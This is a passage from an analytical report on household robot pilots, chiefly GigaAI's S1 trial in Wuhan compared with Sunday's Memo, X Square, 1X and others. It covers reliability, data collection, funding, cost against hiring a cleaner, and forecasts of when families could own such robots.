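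Even at a 99.1 per cent success rate, about one in eight baskets of 15 garments would contain at least one failure. This would hardly bother a family, since a badly folded shirt does not stop the robot from folding the next one. The roboticist Ayanna Howard, who heads Spelman College in Atlanta, similarly said in the Business Insider report that a robot that drops a shirt usually does no damage. Folding also lets the robot stay in one place while people bring the clothes to it.

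GigaAI has chosen a much harder test, because the S1 has to do several chores, some involving hot food, in different rooms. Sunday argues that a robot that does every task at 60 per cent reliability may be less useful than one that does a few valuable tasks reliably. That seems right for the household. A family can hand over the laundry if it comes back folded nearly every time, but the family has to watch a robot that does seven chores and fails at a third of them. The argument for GigaAI's approach is that few families need a large machine in the flat just to fold clothes. One person who saw Sunday's announcement asked whether folding was Memo's only skill.

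周 reports that before Sunday sent out any robots, it also ran more than 4,400 hours of evaluation with over 2,000 garments, and 50 hours of hardware tests on every robot, including vibration and impact. The evaluation comes to about 60 hours for each estimated hour of folding in the families' homes. GigaAI has not said what tests an S1 must pass before it enters a family's flat.

The data terms are less clear. Sunday advertises Memo as a robot that does not need to learn through teleoperation in the customer's home. People occasionally took control during the test, but the claim can still be true because rescuing a robot is different from training it. A family that chose Memo to keep strangers from looking through its cameras would still want to know that they sometimes can. The robots also temporarily carried lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to record data for a future camera-only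 system. *Robots, Finally at Home*, a page by the investor Bain Capital Ventures, goes further and says that every interaction with a deployed Memo becomes training data. Sunday has not announced what its test households pay, if anything. Memo won't be on sale until the test is over.

Figure AI, another American company, has published less about its work in homes. 凤凰网科技 lists it among the companies that see laundry as a way to get robots into homes, and Sacra reports that it gathers video of people in housing run by the property company Brookfield. The video captures some of the variety of real homes without Figure having to put robots in them. The number of Figure robots in homes, any loan terms and any measured results from a household are unknown.

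In July, Weave Robotics opened pre-orders for a cheaper machine, the Isaac 1, at $7,999 or $449 a month. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) describes it as designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. Weave expected to start deliveries later in 2026, but the number delivered is not known. The history of earlier laundry machines is a reason to be cautious about such dates. The Japanese company behind the $16,000 Laundroid filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and FoldiMate showed its machine at several trade fairs but never delivered it.

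### Does a robot learn more by staying or by visiting?

GigaAI plans to leave each robot with one family, while X Square takes its robots to a new home on almost every visit.

The main argument for visiting is variety. In the *π0.5* experiment, a model generally did better when its training examples came from more locations, and Sunday's July experiments also suggest that variety helps. Sunday trained several versions of its model on different amounts of data from a diverse collection of household recordings, then gave them all the same final training in its own facilities. It tested each version about 50 times in familiar settings and 50 in new ones.

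| Share of the diverse recordings used | Success in familiar settings | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Without the diverse recordings, the model performed almost perfectly in familiar settings but was nearly useless elsewhere. The S1's success in a flat where it had trained is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in other flats.

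But these recordings came from people who wore Sunday's sensor gloves while doing their own chores, not from visiting robots. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported about 10 million such episodes from more than 500 homes. A company that wants only variety therefore hardly needs to send robots, and gloves also cost less. Sacra puts the cost of a glove and camera kit at $400, so equipping 500 homes would cost about $200,000, the same as building ten Memos by hand at Sunday's estimate of $20,000 each.

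The quality of the recordings mattered as well as the quantity. Sunday's model succeeded 76 per cent of the time when trained on the best eighth of its data, but only 64 per cent of the time when trained on half of the data without favouring the best examples. So GigaAI could gain more from choosing its recordings well than from running the robots all day.

The first argument for having a robot stay in a home is that the home also changes from day to day. A robot that visits for three hours does not encounter the same kitchen after a birthday party, or with winter coats piled on a chair.

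Short visits to many homes are more likely to reveal unusual household features, but robots that stay in fewer homes are more likely to encounter rare events. Suppose one home in a hundred has a cupboard that the robot cannot open, and the robot discovers this on its first day. Visits to 200 different homes have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one such cupboard, while 100 resident robots have a 63 per cent chance, however long they stay. Now suppose something goes wrong in every home about once a year, such as a bag of flour bursting on the floor. Even if each visit lasted a whole day, 200 visits would have only a 42 per cent chance of including at least one such event. A hundred robots that stayed for 90 days would encounter about 25.

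Leaving a robot in a home also shows how people use it when no engineer is there to explain it. In Sunday's test, families started 77 per cent of tasks by voice at first and 91 per cent a week later. Some family members who had been sceptical became the most active in giving feedback. Families could not tell what Memo would do next after they gave it an order, so the company added a display to its phone app that shows the current task and progress. An X Square customer would be unlikely to raise this problem, because she could ask the engineer.

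Sacra's *First Mover Cost Advantage in Home Robotics* argues that the company with more robots in homes collects more records of failures and gets better at installation, repairs and recovery. A visiting robot goes back to the workshop at the end of the day, so its makers learn little about problems such as a child unplugging the charger.

However, families also adapt to a resident robot. They learn which commands work and where to leave the plates, so the chores may get easier for the robot over time. A rising success rate could partly reflect these changes in the family's behavior. GigaAI could check this by occasionally testing the software from a long-resident robot in a new home.

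On balance, visits and gloves are better for teaching a robot to handle unfamiliar things, while keeping it in a home is better for finding out whether a family can live with it. Sunday used gloves first and resident robots later, which seems sensible. As far as its papers show, GigaAI has much less varied data from occupied homes than Sunday, so the S1 may still need to learn to handle unfamiliar things. GigaAI could get some of both benefits by moving each robot to a new family every month, which would reach 300 families in 90 days.

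### What is distinctive about Wuhan?

The table below includes both Wuhan groups. "Not known" means that no public figure or statement had come to light by early December 2026.

| Pilot | Homes | Time in each home | Cost to the household | Human help | Data terms | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X Square and 58.com | About 200 by June | Three hours per visit | 149 yuan, the price of the cleaner | Cleaner and engineer present; remote help possible | Customer can refuse the robot; company promises to remove identifying details and not share data | Journalists' accounts, no success rate |
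| OneRobotics H1 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Recording is the purpose; household terms not known | Not known |
| 1X NEO | Number delivered not known | Owned or rented by the month | $20,000 or $499 a month | Remote operators at first | Company trains on remotely operated chores | None known from customers' homes |
| Sunday Memo | 20 | Several weeks so far | Not known | Remote help for 0.2% of working time | Robots record training data; full terms not known | 121 sessions, 1,860 garments, no reported hardware failures |
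| Figure | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Company gathers video of people in housing; household terms not known | None known from homes |
| GigaAI, employee-housing test | 100 robots announced; number of occupied flats not known | From about June; end not known | Not known | Not known | General promise to follow the law | None |
| GigaAI, free household trial | 100 planned, none known to have a robot | Not known | Free | Guidance promised; remote help not known | Consent, with use limited to product research | None |

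The free household trial has a distinctive combination of features: the robot would stay in the home, the family would pay nothing, and GigaAI says it is looking for households with older people, children or pets. None of the other companies is known to select families in this way. Sunday drew its homes from a waiting list and 1X takes whoever pays, so neither is likely to reach many people who are frail or short of money. If GigaAI reaches them, it could learn things the other companies would miss, such as whether the robot responds to an 80-year-old with a quiet voice.

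Keeping all the robots in one city also makes them easier to maintain. An engineer could reach most of the flats within a couple of hours, and if one robot had a fault, engineers could quickly check the other 99. But the homes would share a climate, a building industry and many appliance brands, so good results in Wuhan would be only modest evidence of how the robots would do in Beijing homes, and weaker evidence for homes in California.

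In many other ways, the plan resembles the other pilots. Wheels and grippers are common, and every company in the table uses or plans to use recordings of housework to improve its models. Free access is less unusual than it looks, because X Square's customers pay only for the cleaner. Like GigaAI, Sunday fell behind its announcements, with robots in 20 of its planned 50 homes by December.

Sunday calls its 20 homes the largest deployment of robots doing manipulation tasks in the home. X Square had worked in ten times as many homes by June, so the claim must rest on a measure other than the number of homes. The claim would also be hard to defend if 100 S1s had been doing chores for tenants in Optics Valley since the summer, though Sunday may not have known about them or counted them. GigaAI could easily dispute the claim by publishing how many of the flats are occupied and how many chores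 its robots have finished there.

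## Who pays for the free robots, and when could a family buy one?

GigaAI has not said who is paying for the free household trial. It is most likely using investors' money, since it raised 3.5 billion yuan between March and June 2026 and nobody has reported a public subsidy for the trial. As of early December, the company was not known to have set a price for the S1 or started selling it to families.

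### What GigaAI gets in return

The families would give GigaAI recordings of housework, a kind of data that other companies pay for, and reports of faults that never appeared in its own flats. Lending the robots also makes those faults cheaper to fix. If the grippers began to crack after two months, GigaAI could recall all 100 robots because it would still own them, whereas a company that had sold them might owe every customer a repair or a refund.

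The trial has brought GigaAI publicity and could help it sell robots later. According to the company's August text on 中华网, GigaAI and the furniture chain Red Star Macalline plan to test robots that greet and guide shoppers and patrol the malls, and to explore opening showrooms. Shoppers would probably take a home robot more seriously if families in Wuhan already had one.

Huang Quanzhou of the Hubei innovation center told China Daily that the trial would help explore a commercial model that includes maintenance and after-sales service. As an invented example, suppose each robot needs one visit a month from an engineer, who can make three visits a day on 22 working days. Two engineers could look after 100 robots, but 10,000 robots would need about 150 engineers. If a visit cost 300 yuan, GigaAI would spend 3,600 yuan a year on each robot, not including parts. GigaAI needs real figures before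 it can set a price.

### Investors and public money

GigaAI raised 1 billion yuan in March, 1.5 billion in April and 1 billion in June, which took its valuation above 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), Dou reported. The company said it would spend the June money mainly on data and algorithms, its foundation model, and expanding in homes and industry. It also has industrial business to support it, including a June agreement with Longsheng Technology, a car parts manufacturer, to deploy 1,000 Maker robots over three years.

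The trial would cost little compared with these sums. In May, eWeek reported that GigaAI hoped to roughly halve the S1's hardware cost, to below 100,000 yuan, by June 2027. At that month's cost of about 200,000 yuan each, 100 robots would cost about 20 million yuan, or 0.6 per cent of the money raised. Engineers and repairs would cost extra, but GigaAI would get the robots back and could afford the trial without a subsidy.

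Some public money has probably reached the company through its investors. 证券时报's *极佳视界再获10亿元B2轮融资 加速生产力场景规模化落地* lists the backers of the June round, including the China-Belgium fund, Singapore's Lion Partners Capital and the car-parts maker Wanxiang Qianchao. It describes some of the backers as state-backed funds and state-owned investment platforms. They bought shares in the whole company, which is different from paying for families' robots.

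China News Service reported that Hubei province's plan for the humanoid industry includes a 10-billion-yuan fund of funds. Such a fund normally invests in other funds, which then buy stakes in companies. The report does not connect this money with the trial, and 证券时报 does not name the Hubei fund among GigaAI's investors, though its list may be incomplete. Non-cash help would be harder to trace, because the innovation center, which the provincial government helped to create, could lend trainers or rooms without anyone recording a subsidy.

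The province also wants 85 per cent of core components to come from local suppliers (本地化). China News Service gives no deadline and does not say whether the target is measured by the value or the number of parts. Shang Dengke, project manager for GigaAI's S1, said the team was cutting costs through larger production runs and core parts made in China (国产化), not necessarily locally. The two aims would conflict if the cheapest good motor came from Shenzhen rather than Wuhan. Local suppliers could at least deliver spare parts quickly when a family's robot breaks down.

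房 and colleagues reported that two central government bodies had also called for robots to be in regular use on the scale of ten thousand units by the end of 2026. No source connects the Wuhan trial with that campaign either.

### Hardware cost, sale price and running cost

Reports on the S1 sometimes confuse GigaAI's cost to build the robot with the price a family would pay. eWeek and tech360.tv describe the June 2027 target as a hardware cost of less than about $14,700. humanoid.guide, citing Fast Company, says the robot will go on sale that month for about $15,000. The amounts and dates are so similar that somebody probably mistook the cost target for a price.

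Two other Chinese humanoid makers are useful comparisons. TechNode reported a statement on costs by EngineAI, which is based in Shenzhen, and *EngineAI taking orders for 'worker robot'*, from the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, gives the price of EngineAI's T800. *The Floor*, a newsletter on Chinese AI by chinaaidispatch, has figures for Unitree's G1.

| Robot | Amount | What it measures | Source |
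|---|---|---|---|
| Home robot in GigaAI's survey | 50,000 to 100,000 yuan | Price that the public finds acceptable | China Daily |
| S1, May 2026 | About 200,000 yuan | Hardware cost, implied by the target | eWeek |
| S1, target for June 2027 | Below 100,000 yuan | Hardware cost | eWeek |
| EngineAI, August 2026 | Below 100,000 yuan | Cost of a humanoid for practical work | TechNode |
| EngineAI T800 | From 180,000 yuan | Sale price | Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission |
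| Unitree G1 | 41,600 yuan | Cost of parts | chinaaidispatch |
| Unitree G1 | 85,000 yuan | Sale price | chinaaidispatch |

Unitree sells the G1 for about twice the cost of its parts. The difference has to cover assembly, tax, research, warranty repairs and profit. At the same markup, an S1 with 100,000 yuan of hardware would sell for about 204,000 yuan, twice the highest price that GigaAI's survey found acceptable. To sell it for 100,000 yuan, GigaAI would have to cut the hardware cost to about 49,000 yuan. So GigaAI could meet its 2027 target and still have a robot that most families consider too expensive.

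The maker could also accept a smaller margin and charge a monthly fee. Zhou Jian, chief executive of the robot maker UBTech, expects lifelike humanoids to bring in money from both sales and long-term fees, according to Yicai's *最高近百万元的“赛博伴侣”，谁会买单？* (2026). Zhou also argues that 100,000 to 200,000 yuan would not be expensive for a robot that did housework, offered emotional support and looked beautiful.

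There is little evidence of what people would pay. GigaAI has not said whom it surveyed or how many people answered, and people can call a price acceptable without committing to buy. UBTech took more than 11,000 advance orders for its U1 companion robot, whose full-size versions start at 169,800 yuan, but customers placed them before they knew the price. The U1 does not do housework, so even firm orders would not show much about demand for the S1.

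EngineAI's statement makes GigaAI's cost target more believable. EngineAI's chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, said that comparable robots had cost more than 1 million yuan three years earlier. A tenfold fall in three years means costs more than halved each year, and GigaAI wants to halve the S1's cost in about 13 months. If it succeeded and then halved the cost again by mid-2028, an S1 with Unitree's markup would sell for about 100,000 yuan. But costs may not keep falling this fast for long, because a robot of this size still needs a certain amount of metal, motors and batteries. Zhao's figure also does not show what EngineAI's customers pay, and the T800 was on sale for considerably more.

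Electricity would be a minor expense. A robot averaging 200 watts for eight hours a day would use about 580 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost roughly 350 yuan at 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Repairs, a new battery and any software fee would cost much more, but GigaAI has not published a figure for any of them.

### Would a cleaner be cheaper?

A robot that costs 100,000 yuan and lasts five years costs 20,000 yuan a year before repairs. At 50 yuan an hour, the same money would buy 400 hours of cleaning a year, or nearly eight hours a week. The 50-yuan rate is an assumption for Wuhan, but it is very close to the hourly rate for X Square's cleaning visits, which Asia News Network reported cost the same with or without the robot. At 40 yuan an hour, a family could buy 500 hours.

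The robot would have to save the family 66 minutes every day of the year to match 400 hours of cleaning. The table below is again based on ten six-minute chores a day, ten minutes spent clearing the floor, and two minutes lost on each failure before somebody does the chore by hand.

| Chores completed out of ten | Time saved per day | Hours saved per year | Cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
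| 10 | 50 minutes | 304 | 66 yuan |
| 9 | 42 minutes | 256 | 78 yuan |
| 7 | 26 minutes | 158 | 126 yuan |
| 5 | 10 minutes | 61 | 329 yuan |
| 3 | None; the family loses 6 minutes | None | Not applicable |

Even a robot that never failed would cost more per hour of work than the cleaner, because ten short chores do not add up to enough work. If it succeeded seven times out of ten, it would cost two and a half times as much per hour as the cleaner. Monthly engineer visits, at 3,600 yuan a year, and 350 yuan for electricity would raise the annual cost to about 24,000 yuan, enough to pay the cleaner for 480 hours. If the robot lasted only three years, its purchase price alone would come to 33,000 yuan a year.

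A slow robot is less of a problem if it works while the family is out. It could take about seven times as long as a person and still do 66 minutes' worth of human work on one eight-hour charge. Some robots are slower. Shen and Du relayed complaints, probably about another company's robot, that folding one garment often took more than ten minutes. At ten minutes per garment, a robot would fold 48 in eight hours, saving the family 24 minutes if a person needs 30 seconds for each. Even if the robot never failed and always had enough laundry, each hour saved would cost 137 yuan.

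The comparison leaves out some advantages on both sides. A cleaner can scrub a bath, notice a leak and deal with an unfamiliar stain, and a family can stop hiring one without losing 100,000 yuan. But a cleaner who comes twice a week cannot clear the table after every meal or bring a glass of water at night. For the 75-year-old couple who wrote to GigaAI, a few minutes of reliable help when they need it could be worth far more than the hourly rate. The robot would make the most financial sense where it is busy all day, as it might be in a care home.

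### When might ordinary families own one?

Shang told China News Service that home robots could reach ordinary families in three to five years, or between 2029 and 2031. The reporter called this an optimistic estimate. Shang expected cheaper production to make the robots affordable, and better hardware and software to make them more efficient.

Huang Quanzhou expects humanoids to become more common in expensive residential communities and care homes within one to three years. Better technology and lower costs from mass production would then bring more of them into ordinary homes "over the next five years and beyond", in China Daily's wording. Huang also points to demand from an ageing population.

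Huang's forecast may be compatible with Shang's, though it sounds more cautious. The reporter asked Shang when robots would be in ordinary homes the way cars are, while Huang compared them with refrigerators and washing machines, which far more Chinese families own. Huang's order of adoption is also plausible, because a care home has staff who can supervise a robot and residents who can share the cost.

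Others in the industry expect rapid progress by 2028. Zhu Zheng predicted major advances in selling household robots by then, eWeek reported. Wang He, founder of the Beijing robot company Galbot, told China Daily (2026) in July that humanoids could have their "ChatGPT moment" by the end of 2028, meaning a breakthrough that lets ordinary people see their practical value. Wang based this on how fast companies are collecting data and on signs that their models are converging. All these optimists make humanoids or help promote them, so they have an interest in predicting early dates.

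Sceptics doubt that the robots will be useful enough. Designer Mark Rolston dismissed household humanoids as something for rich people to show off and said, "It won't get anything done." That is too strong, because robots made by Sunday have already folded laundry in families' homes. Wang Xingxing, the chief executive of Unitree, saw "significant potential" in the home but called it "challenging" for now. His caution carries some weight because Unitree would profit from a large home market.

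Chen Yihao of Tsinghua University told 房 and colleagues that collecting enough data to train a general household robot could take more than a hundred years by the traditional method, in which real robots go from place to place. Chen's own center instead has people wear sensors while they do housework. It expects to record 600,000 hours this year and aims for 1.5 million in 2027. The hundred-year estimate applies only to the traditional method, so it isn't a reason to doubt Shang's dates.

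Wu Yiming, who runs a robotics company in Xi'an, believes that more data will not be enough. Wu argues that a robot should be able to recognize a new cup without having seen ten thousand others, and that this requires a breakthrough in basic theory. If Wu is right, nobody can predict when home robots will be ready. However, Wu's company sells a competing approach, and Sunday's tests in unfamiliar homes suggest that training on varied data can work well, at least for folding clothes. It is not yet clear whether the same method can make a robot reliable at seven chores, some involving hot food.

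Setup time may be another obstacle. AgiBot, a Shanghai company that expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots this year, needed about four months to get its first factory workstation running but only one to two weeks for each copy, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The copies are quicker partly because factory workstations are much more alike than homes are. If an engineer had to spend ten working days in each flat at 1,000 yuan a day, setup would add a tenth to the cost of a 100,000-yuan robot, and few families would put up with the visits. For robots to spread on Shang's schedule, families would need to be able to start using them within hours, with little more setup than the S1's automatic scan of the rooms.
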